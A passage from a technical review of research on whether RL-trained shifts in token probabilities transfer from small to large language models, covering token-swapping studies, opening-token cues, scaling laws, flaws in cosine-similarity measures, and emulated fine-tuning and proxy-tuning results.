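| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
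| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's is enough to raise its accuracy to the RL model's level, and replacing a similar share of the RL model's tokens with the base model's removes the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the cap on swaps rose, so the gain is spread over many decisions, though the first few swaps already had a measurable effect.

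The base tokens that ruined the RL model's solutions mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the RL model's choices. A poorly matched source pair could therefore undo the benefit of transfer without introducing anything that looks like a mistake. On the 2025 AIME, swapping base tokens into the SimpleRL model's text lowered its accuracy below the base model's, so mixing two models seems to do some harm beyond removing what RL added. Swapping SimpleRL tokens into the base model's text scored slightly above the SimpleRL model, but with 30 problems a difference of a point or two may be chance.

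These experiments need the RL-trained model at every position to determine where to swap tokens, so they don't show that a large model lacks only 38 well-chosen words. In transfer, the right positions have to be identified using the small source pair.

The Qwen team also tried to use the sparsity to improve training. They ran DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter math model and gave more weight to tokens whose distributions had just changed the most. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. However, giving more weight to the tokens that had changed the *least* raised it to 44.9%, so the gain is not evidence that the most-changed tokens are the ones to train on.

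### The opening of a response

In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a much sharper peak. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO on math problems, then fed the resulting solutions to both the original and trained models. The KL divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterward.

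RL raised the probability of Olmo starting its response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay" from 14% to 65%, and of Qwen3 starting with "Alright," from 4% to 58%. Wang and colleagues then inserted these openings into the responses of the base models, without RL, and let them continue. Olmo's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. Qwen3's rose from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained version. The opening also made Olmo's responses longer, but length does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long that scored worse than having no fixed opening.

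The training data largely explains this. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint. The retrained model solved 37.2% of the MATH500 problems with "Chicken" as the fixed opening. A model retrained on the unedited data solved 2.4% with the same opening, and sometimes made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead.

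This suggests that some transfers may succeed because of two opening tokens, and the rest of the shift might contribute little. Models of one family usually share much of their training data, so a small source pair may raise the probability of an opening that also works for a larger model in the family. One could test this by comparing the steered model with the same target given a good fixed opening. Without that comparison, a gain in accuracy does not show that the two models share reasoning decisions throughout the answer.

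In the swapping experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, accuracy kept rising as the system inserted more RL tokens. The difference could come from the base models, since Olmo had seen many ready-made reasoning examples and may only have needed a cue to imitate them. It could also come from the RL, which used different methods and training problems.

### How the shift grows during training

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed a fixed set of solutions written by the base model to successive checkpoints and fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability over training. The line typically accounted for about 80% of the variation (an R² of 0.8), and R² stayed above 0.7 across 13 settings that included models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several RL methods. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely,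 while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely.

If every token's log-probability changed linearly during RL, a run stopped halfway would produce half the final shift at every token, and doubling the transfer strength would make up for the missing training. The study by Wang and colleagues gives some support for this. They extrapolated the trend in the log-probabilities beyond the training they had done, and the predictions did 4.2% better on average than standard RL, partly because they avoided a collapse late in training.

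But an R² of 0.7 is a lenient test of straightness, since a curve that makes 92% of its total movement in the first half of training and then levels off would still score 0.74. The results show that tokens' log-probabilities mostly keep moving in the same direction, not that they change at a constant rate. The results also describe each model separately, so the log-probability of "wait" could rise in a straight line at both 1.5 and 32 billion parameters but five times as fast in one as in the other.

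*Sparse but Critical* reports that in a DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the set of strongly changed tokens came to resemble the final set only gradually, with a sharp rise in similarity near the end. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the finding above, because a small JS divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. A token that moves in a straight line and ends with a divergence of 0.15 will not pass 0.1 until about 80% of the way through.

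### Comparing the shifts of different sizes

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between models in *Cross-model Control*, though after supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. They trained Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on the same 52,000 instructions with answers. They then ran the models on one answer to the question "What causes the northern lights?" and plotted the shifts of the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position as heat maps. The maps looked very similar, even between Llama and Mistral. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the result raises the possibility that shifts look alike after almost any training on the same data, with or without RL.

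Ouyang and colleagues tested this directly for RL. They took 50 solutions written by the RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model and fed them to the source pairs at each size. At every position, they computed the cosine similarity between the shifts of two sizes, then averaged it over the solution. Pairs of sizes with more similar shifts had higher recovery rates, meaning transfer between them closed more of the accuracy gap. On the project page, they call the similarity a "strong indicator of transferability".

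The correlation is based on at most six pairs of models, because there are only four model sizes. Similarity in size could also explain it, since models of neighbouring sizes may resemble each other in many ways unrelated to RL. In addition, the smallest source model was trained with a different prompt format from the others during RL. Ouyang and colleagues give this as a reason for its weaker transfer, and the difference could have lowered its cosine similarity as well.

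There is a more basic problem with the measure. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and suppose that RL shifts one model's logits by (1, −1, 0) and another's by (−1, 1, 0). The two changes are exactly opposite, and their cosine similarity is −1. Now add 10 to every number in both shifts. Softmax ignores a constant, so both models' probabilities stay the same and the changes are still opposite. But the shifts are now (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10), and their cosine similarity is

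(11×9 + 9×11 + 10×10) / (11² + 9² + 10²) = 298/302 = 0.987

The error can also make identical RL changes look nearly opposite. If both models have the shift (1, −1, 0), adding 10 to every entry of one and subtracting 10 from every entry of the other gives a similarity of −0.987.

Ordinary RL training doesn't determine this constant, because it uses only the probabilities. The *RAST* test uses raw logit differences, so its cosines reflect both changes in token probabilities and an offset that doesn't affect the text. The offset may be small enough in these models for the results to hold, but the paper doesn't measure it.

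### Which controls would help

The obvious correction is to centre each shift by subtracting its average over the vocabulary before computing the cosine. Using log-probabilities, as in *Cross-model Control*, is not enough. Suppose RL raises one token from 10% to 90% in a small model and a different token from 10% to 90% in a large one, and the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. In each model, every other token's log-probability falls by 2.2. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the two shifts are equal for all but two of them, so their cosine similarity is nearly 1. After centring, it is close to 0, which is correct because the two models learned to write different words.

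Even after centring, the many tokens that neither model would ever write can dominate the comparison. Suppose the only two plausible tokens have centred shifts of (2, −2) in one model and (−2, 2) in the other. Suppose also that each of the 150,000 implausible tokens shifts by the same amount in both models, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. The cosine similarity is then 0.99, although the plausible tokens shift in opposite directions in the two models. The comparison should therefore include only likely tokens, or weight each token by its probability. *Sparse but Critical* suggests that a short list would be enough at most positions, since the top token after RL was nearly always among the base model's most likely tokens.

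The average similarity in *RAST* can also hide the positions where RL reversed a decision, because it weights all positions equally and RL leaves the great majority nearly unchanged. If the similarity were 0.9 at 95% of positions and 0 at the other 5%, the average would still be 0.86.

*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem with ratios of tiny probabilities. If the tokens that the target favours have a total probability of only ε under both source models, and the source models otherwise agree, those tokens can have large shifts even though the JS divergence, which is proportional to ε, is close to zero. Zhao and colleagues then used shifts from small pairs to train larger models. Training on only the 10% of positions with the highest divergence beat training on all positions in seven of eight settings and matched it in the eighth. Training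 on the positions with the lowest divergence made a model worse than it was before. The shifts at those positions therefore seem to be mostly noise or even harmful, so a test of similarity should give them little weight.

Even a centred and weighted cosine needs a baseline, and the similarity of two random directions is too low a one. In 150,000 dimensions it is very close to zero, whereas two fine-tuned models may be similar because both learned to use a certain answer format or to stop at the right point. A better baseline would be the similarity between the small model's RL shift and the shift from some unrelated fine-tuning of the large model, such as training on translation. If that were nearly as high as the original cosine, the original cosine would mostly reflect what all fine-tuning has in common.

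Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, applied some of these controls to transfer by training. They centred the training signal at each position and used only the top 16 tokens. With Qwen3-8B as the target, source pairs that differed by RL or supervised fine-tuning raised its average score by 9.8 to 32.2 points. Four pairs that differed only in size, with a larger model in place of the trained one, gave much smaller gains, even though the larger model was better in every pair. So the target benefits when the difference between the source models comes from training on the task, and a difference in quality alone is not enough. Supervised fine-tuning pairs transferred too, which again suggests that what the models share is not specific to RL.

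These results measure only how much the target improves. None of these studies repeats the cosine test between sizes with centred shifts, likely tokens and an unrelated fine-tune for comparison. That experiment would take little compute, since the model pairs are public and only the unrelated fine-tune requires training.

### The divergence at "check"

Ouyang and colleagues also report a KL divergence of 837.9 at the word "check", compared with less than 1 at most other tokens, and take it as a sign that the method activates reasoning. They compare the large base model with the same model after adding the transferred shift. The result therefore shows where the small pair's shift changes the large model's predictions, but not whether RL on the large model itself would have changed them at the same tokens.

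The KL divergence of 837.9 is hard to believe. Adding a shift to a model's logits cannot produce a KL divergence greater than the difference between the shift's largest and smallest entries. A divergence of 837.9 would therefore require two tokens whose shifts differ by at least that much, which would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 10^364. Differences between a model's logits are normally in the tens at most, and RL changes them by much less. A calculation error seems more likely, such as applying the formula to logits instead of probabilities. "Check" may well be among the words that the transferred shift affects most, but the figure is not a reliable measure of the size of that effect.

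## What happens when RL is run separately at several model sizes

Researchers can also test size-invariance without transferring anything, by running the same RL on models of several sizes and comparing what each one learns. If RL changes a large model differently from a small one, a shift taken from the small pair cannot match the large model's own, though it might still raise accuracy. It is easier to refute the hypothesis this way than to confirm it, because two models can reach similar results through different changes to the tokens they produce.

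### The same pretraining data, different formats

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of a difference between model sizes. Most developers don't disclose their pretraining data, so Zhao and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on the same mixtures of mathematical text and worked solutions. The solutions came from three synthetic datasets with recognisable formats. Those in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then ran RL on grade-school word problems and counted how many of the models' answers followed each format.

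At both sizes, one format came to dominate the model's output. With a mixture of all three formats, the small model wrote almost only TinyGSM code before finishing its first pass through the training problems. The large model moved to natural language, although that was its least common format before RL. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large model is better at getting the right answer in natural language, while the small one relies on simple code.

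Adding the small pair's shift to the large model would therefore push it towards code, away from the format its own RL favoured. The study didn't test this, so we don't know how much it would reduce accuracy. Both models are also tiny compared with those in the transfer experiments, and RL may well favour the same format at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Size is not the only influence, because RL can move two models of the same size toward different formats even when their answers looked much alike beforehand. One 150-million-parameter model, which had seen the OpenMathInstruct1 data four times in pretraining, began RL with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and ended up using TinyGSM's. Another model of that size had seen the same data eight times and began with a similar split, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though its TinyGSM answers were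 more accurate at the start.

### Learning speed

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how accuracy improves at each size. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the same settings and the same set of about 50,000 math problems. Their fitted law is

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

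where L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, N is its number of parameters, and X is the amount of RL, measured in computation or in training data. E(N) sets the overall level of the line. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency, and doubling X multiplies the error by 2^(−k). It depends on size as

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

so it rises with size, reaches half its maximum at N₀ parameters, and then levels off.

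Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps for the same compute. A scaling law fitted to the models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion model. A law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with an R² above 0.99.

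RL for agents that use tools shows a similar pattern. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned faster and more steadily than models of 1.5 and 3 billion, and the gap in success rates widened during training. When the reward depended only on final success, the smallest model showed no clear improvement early on.

These results are evidence against size-invariance in the sense of equal gains, but we can't tell from them whether the shifts are equal. Under the theory of KL-penalised RL, equal shifts for whole answers mean equal changes in the log-odds of being right. Suppose the same increase in computation reduces a small model's error from 90% to 81% and a large model's from 50% to 45%. Both errors fall by a tenth, so the models have the same learning efficiency. But if all the problems are equally hard, the log-odds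 rise by 0.75 for the small model and by only 0.20 for the large one.

Whether RL gains appear to depend on model size can also depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues used the same recipe to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from their token-swapping experiments and the 8-billion-parameter version. Both gained 13.3 points on MATH500. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model gained 10.6 points and the larger one 6.7. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model gained 13.1 points and the larger one 5.4.

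Accuracy curves are even less informative about individual tokens. In *Echo Chamber*, accuracy rose at both model sizes while one model shifted toward code and the other toward prose. Answer length is also an unreliable guide to what a model has learned. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which supplied the main *RAST* source pairs, covers ten base models, including every Qwen2.5 size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models developed differently during RL, and longer answers did not always come with more checking.

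Side effects can also depend on model size. After Tan and colleagues trained models on math, the larger models' scores on a set of logic puzzles fell. Transferring from a small source pair might therefore avoid some of the damage that RL on the large target would do. This would be useful, but it would also mean that the effects of RL are not invariant to model size.

### Pretraining data and size

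Larger models also tend to be better pretrained, which makes it hard to tell how much size contributes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, separated the effects of size and pretraining in chess, where models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on different amounts of data from human games. After supervised training on examples of reasoning about moves, they ran RL on models of four sizes, between 20 and 680 million parameters, using chess puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

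Their law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

Here C is the computation spent on RL, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the performance at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in new games, almost determined the ranking of the models after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. The correlation between g and the logarithm of T was 0.84. When Shen and colleagues fitted g using both tokens and model size, tokens had the larger coefficient, though larger models still improved slightly faster.

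Larger models also reach a lower pretraining loss, an effect of size that this comparison leaves out. Shen and colleagues used the law to project the best use of computation for 13 sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, but those results are simulations. They checked the pattern outside chess by training a language model on mathematical text and running RL from 14 points in its pretraining. The later checkpoints again performed better and improved faster, but all of them had 1 billion parameters, so this check didn't test the effect of size. If the chess result holds for language models, someone choosing a source pair should consider how it was pretrained at least as carefully as how big it is.

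In chess, one can also compare the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. This could be a serious problem for transfer. A puzzle that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so RL could strengthen a wrong move in the small model and the right move in the large one. Transferring the small model's shift would then push the large model towards the wrong move. Shen and colleagues grouped puzzles by a fixed difficulty rating and did not compare the same puzzle across model sizes, so nobody has yet shown how often this happens.

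### Starting probabilities

RL can reward only what a model produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with a toy task that rewards a model for producing a particular film quotation. They ran RL on four models, both as they were and after supervised training that made the quotation more likely. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

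| Model | Before RL | After RL | With supervised training, before RL | With supervised training, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation, while a slightly smaller one went from producing it 3.5% of the time to nearly 100%. All four models succeeded when their starting probability was high enough. Size matters here mainly because larger models usually start with a better chance of success on real problems.

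The example also shows that transfer could succeed even where size-invariance fails. If the vocabularies match, applying the shift from the Qwen2-7B pair to Qwen3-8B would probably make it produce the quotation, something its own RL could not do.

The limit depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10%, while giving partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. The partial-credit reward required knowing the solution in advance, and the model was tested on the same problem it was trained on, so the result shows what RL can do with a reward far more informative than the usual check of the final answer.

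*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a related result from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a model trained with RL, made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct much better at reasoning, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. This suggests that the large model already had abilities that the small ones lacked, in which case RL would start from different abilities at each size.

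The small models got better at predicting reasoning traces, as measured by validation loss, even though their answers didn't improve. Their token probabilities may therefore have shifted in a useful direction, but the models weren't capable enough to take advantage of it. A source pair that shows little gain might still help a larger target.

### Interference between problems

All the training problems share one set of weights, so learning one problem can affect another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate the effect of one update. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ changes by about

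η × K × A

where η is the learning rate and A is positive if y scored above average. K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which measures how much a change that favours y also favours y′. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the answer to the other less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues had the base model answer the training problems and found that its correct answers became less and less likely during GRPO. Answers that were already common in the base model came up most in training and received most of the reinforcement, while rare correct answers received little. The researchers call this a winner-take-all effect. It also affected styles of answer. Qwen2.5-Math models that had used both code and natural language moved almost entirely to natural language, which was a disadvantage on Minerva, a test where their code had been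 more accurate.

They report more interference in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model than in the 1.5-billion one, and conclude that interference is worse in larger models. The comparison covers only two sizes of one family, and their results for coverage, measured by pass@k, are mixed. At large k, RL lowered the larger model's score more than the smaller one's on three of four tests. On the fourth, the 2024 AIME, the larger model gained 2.9 points and the smaller one lost 8.1. Averaged over the four tests, the larger model lost 3.9 points and the smaller one 4.5.

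For transfer, which problems interfere matters more than the total amount of interference. K depends on the model's own gradients, so two problems may interfere in a small model but not in a large one. Applying the small pair's shift to the large model would then suppress answers that the large model's own RL would have left unchanged.

### Does RL add abilities or select them?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, which measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains the usual interpretation. If RL improves single-attempt accuracy but the base model catches up when both get many attempts, RL has mainly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model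 solves problems that the base model still fails after equally many attempts, RL has extended what the model can do.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for selection in 2025. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, they found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k when k is large. *What Broke & Why* concludes from a similar result that RL "does not expand" ability. In that paper, RL raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a fall of that size on a 30-problem test would be one problem.

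There is also evidence that RL can broaden coverage. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model solved many more BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts after RL. A Gemma model's coverage of the same task also rose, even though its single-attempt accuracy fell. They also cite work in which prolonged RL broadened coverage. In the chess experiments, pass@16 rose sharply early in RL for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed flat or fell slightly for the larger ones. This effect of RL therefore also differs by size, as would be expected if coverage grows mainly where the model starts out weak.

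Neither kind of result settles the question, because no number of attempts can distinguish a very rare solution from an impossible one. Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of a base model's successes at large k may involve no valid reasoning.

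By late 2026 the evidence pointed to both effects, depending on the task, the base model and the training data. Cheng and colleagues proved that coverage can rise or fall without the model gaining any new strategies. They also found that adding 5,000 coding problems to the math training reversed the change in coverage on a competitive programming test. The training method matters too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems that its greedy answer got wrong, and penalised it for forgetting its earlier answers. Its coverage of the 2025 AIME rose from 67.6% to 72.0%, whereas standard GRPO had lowered it to 58.6%.

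Even if RL only selects, it does more than make the model favour its most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours the likeliest ones, and found no consistent gain on the AIME. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 problems fell from 20.0% to 16.7%, while RL raised it to 26.7%. If RL only sharpened the model's distribution in this way, one could sharpen the large model directly without using a small one, so the result leaves a possible role for a source pair.

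The selection view, which *RAST* assumes, makes transfer more likely to work, because the source pair would only have to signal when to use abilities that the large model already has. That signal can be as simple as a fixed opening. On the AIME, Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain from RL just by starting the 4-billion-parameter base model's answers with "Alright".

But even if RL only selects among behaviors learned in pretraining, it can select different ones at different model sizes. In *Echo Chamber*, both models had learned the same formats in pretraining, and RL selected a different one in each. If RL instead taught the small model something new, and this changed its token probabilities, applying that change to the larger model could still transfer some of what the small model learned.

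### Small models as stand-ins

AI researchers often use small models to predict the behaviour of a large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two assumptions behind this practice. The simpler one is that a change in training has the same effect at every model size. The other is that the effect varies with size in a way that several small models can be used to predict. Adding a small pair's shift at full strength relies on the first assumption. Estimating the right transfer strength from pairs of several sizes would rely on the second, and the smooth law found by Tan and colleagues gives some hope that this would work, at least for a single overall strength.

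Predictions from small models to larger ones have worked best for pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with size. König and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used small models to predict the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model accurately, with a thousandth of the computation. Predictions often fail when the training recipe changes. They cannot work for behaviour that appears only above a certain size, because RL on a model below that size has no examples of the behaviour to reinforce.

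König and colleagues also stress that experiments on small models alone can never establish that a result holds at a larger scale, so someone has to check it there. For transfer, that means running RL on the large model and comparing the resulting shift with the one transferred from the small model. This uses the computation that transfer was supposed to save. One such run could still be worthwhile if it validated a source pair for many later targets, but the *Echo Chamber* results suggest that a change in the pretraining data could be enough to invalidate the check.

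## Chat-model experiments that mix pretraining and fine-tuning sizes

In October 2023, Mitchell and colleagues ran the first experiment to vary the size of the base model independently of the size of the model pair that supplies the shift. They called the method emulated fine-tuning and tried it on chat models, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model to answer questions and follow instructions. This work predates RL with verifiable rewards, and most of the models were not trained with RL. It is still a useful test of size-invariance, because fine-tuned versions existed at both sizes and they could transfer the shift from small to large or from large to small.

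### Up-scaling and down-scaling

The experiment used three model families. The Llama 2 base and chat models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. The Llama 1 base models had 7 and 65 billion, but the largest chat version, Vicuna, had only 33 billion.

Mitchell and colleagues compared each family's small and large chat models with two combinations. Up-scaling adds the small pair's shift to the large base model, and down-scaling adds the large pair's shift to the small base model. Down-scaling has no practical use, since anyone who can run it already has the large chat model, but it helps in studying the shift.

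Each system answered 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset published by Anthropic and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 graded helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, and factuality by counting errors. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the small chat model scores 0 and the large one scores 1.

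If size-invariance held, the two shifts would be equal. Down-scaling would then reproduce the small chat model and score 0 on both measures, and up-scaling would reproduce the large chat model and score 1. The table compares these predictions with the results in the 2024 conference version of Mitchell and colleagues' paper.

| | Up-scaling, helpfulness | Up-scaling, factuality | Down-scaling, helpfulness | Down-scaling, factuality |
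|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if shifts are equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 1, dialogue | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Llama 1, ELI5 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon, dialogue | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −2.39 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.64 | −1.53 |
| Llama 2, dialogue | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Published average | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

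The prediction fails most clearly for helpfulness. If the shifts were equal, down-scaling would have gained none of the large chat model's advantage, but it gained between 64% and 91%. Up-scaling never gained more than 40%. The large model's shift must have contained something useful that the small model's lacked. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a finding that pretraining mainly supplies facts and fine-tuning mainly supplies helpfulness. They don't discuss what it implies for size-invariance, but it's hard to reconcile with equal shifts.

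Fine-tuning may change the large model in the same way as the small one, but by a larger amount. A higher transfer strength would then correct the difference, but these experiments did not vary the transfer strength. The developers may also have used different fine-tuning data for the two models, in which case size would not be the only reason for the difference.

Up-scaling did better on factuality, achieving nearly 70% of the gain. However, much of this gain doesn't require the shifts to agree. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours a place as the answer but can't identify the right one. The large base model can identify the right place but might give his year of birth instead, so any shift that favours places over years will produce the right answer.

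The published average of 0.31 for down-scaling and factuality is misleading. The down-scaled Falcon models made far more errors than the small chat model, and the six scores in that column average −0.35. The average is 0.31 only if the two negative scores are counted as zero. Mitchell and colleagues had to run the large Falcon models at reduced numerical precision for down-scaling, which may have made these results worse.

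GPT-4's grades are also uncertain. Its grades for whether an answer contained any factual error matched those of human raters on only 61 of 100 answers, when random guessing would match about 50. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them. They did no similar check for helpfulness, the measure that provides the strongest evidence against size-invariance.

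Only the Llama 2 chat models were trained with RL, using human feedback. Vicuna and the Falcon chat models had only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations between people and chatbots. The pattern is the same with and without RL, and down-scaling increased helpfulness slightly more in Llama 2 (0.80 on average) than in the other two families (0.70). But the Llama 2 chat models also had supervised fine-tuning before RL, so their shift combines the effects of both. Isolating the effect of RL would require subtracting the model from just before RL.

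### Adjusting the combination

The regrouped form of the rule starts from the small chat model and adds the difference between the large and small base models. Mitchell and colleagues tried multiplying that difference by up to 1.5. This gives the large base model more weight but leaves the small chat model's weight at 1, so it differs from raising the transfer strength.

They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with Llama 2:

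| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 7-billion chat model | 12.8% |
| 70-billion base model | 20.7% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1 | 22.0% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70-billion chat model | 28.0% |

The paper describes the best result as closing 84% of the gap between the two chat models. The recovery rate is 67% when measured from the large base model instead. That rate is only 18% with the ordinary factor of 1, because the shift helped the large base model solve two more problems. On ELI5, a larger factor reduced factual errors but made the answers somewhat less helpful.

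The ratio between the two base models' probabilities can be extreme on unlikely tokens. To guard against this, Mitchell and colleagues kept the ratio only for the smallest set of tokens that together had 95% of the small chat model's probability, and set it to 1 for all other tokens. Errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289, which is probably within noise. Stricter cut-offs of 90% and 80% raised errors to about 0.35. Extreme ratios therefore did little harm in these chat answers, though a solution thousands of tokens long would contain more places where they could cause errors.

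Shifts can also be combined. Mitchell and colleagues trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and added a weighted average of their shifts to a base model. Changing the averaging weights smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining. At a given level of harm, answers were more helpful with the 70-billion-parameter base model than with the 7-billion one. So both shifts were useful at the larger size, although there was no 70-billion model with the same preference training for comparison.

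### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues published proxy-tuning in January 2024. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) calls it almost the same approach as emulated fine-tuning, and the arithmetic is identical when the steering is at full strength. The main difference in testing is that Liu and colleagues used standard benchmarks and compared the steered model with the directly fine-tuned model of the same size.

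They first added the shift from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to the 13- and 70-billion base models. They calculated that this closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion. The table gives the results for the 70-billion model. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 rates the model's answer above a reference answer, GSM contains grade-school math problems, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen measures how often the model writes toxic text.

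| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base plus shift | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 0% | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

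The high average is less impressive than it sounds because the base model is so bad at answering like a chat model. The small chat model alone would close 76% of the same gap. On GSM, where the large chat model is far better than the small one, the steered model gets less than a third of the way from the small model's score to the large one's. The shift also closed less of the GSM gap at 70 billion parameters than at 13 billion, where it closed 77%.

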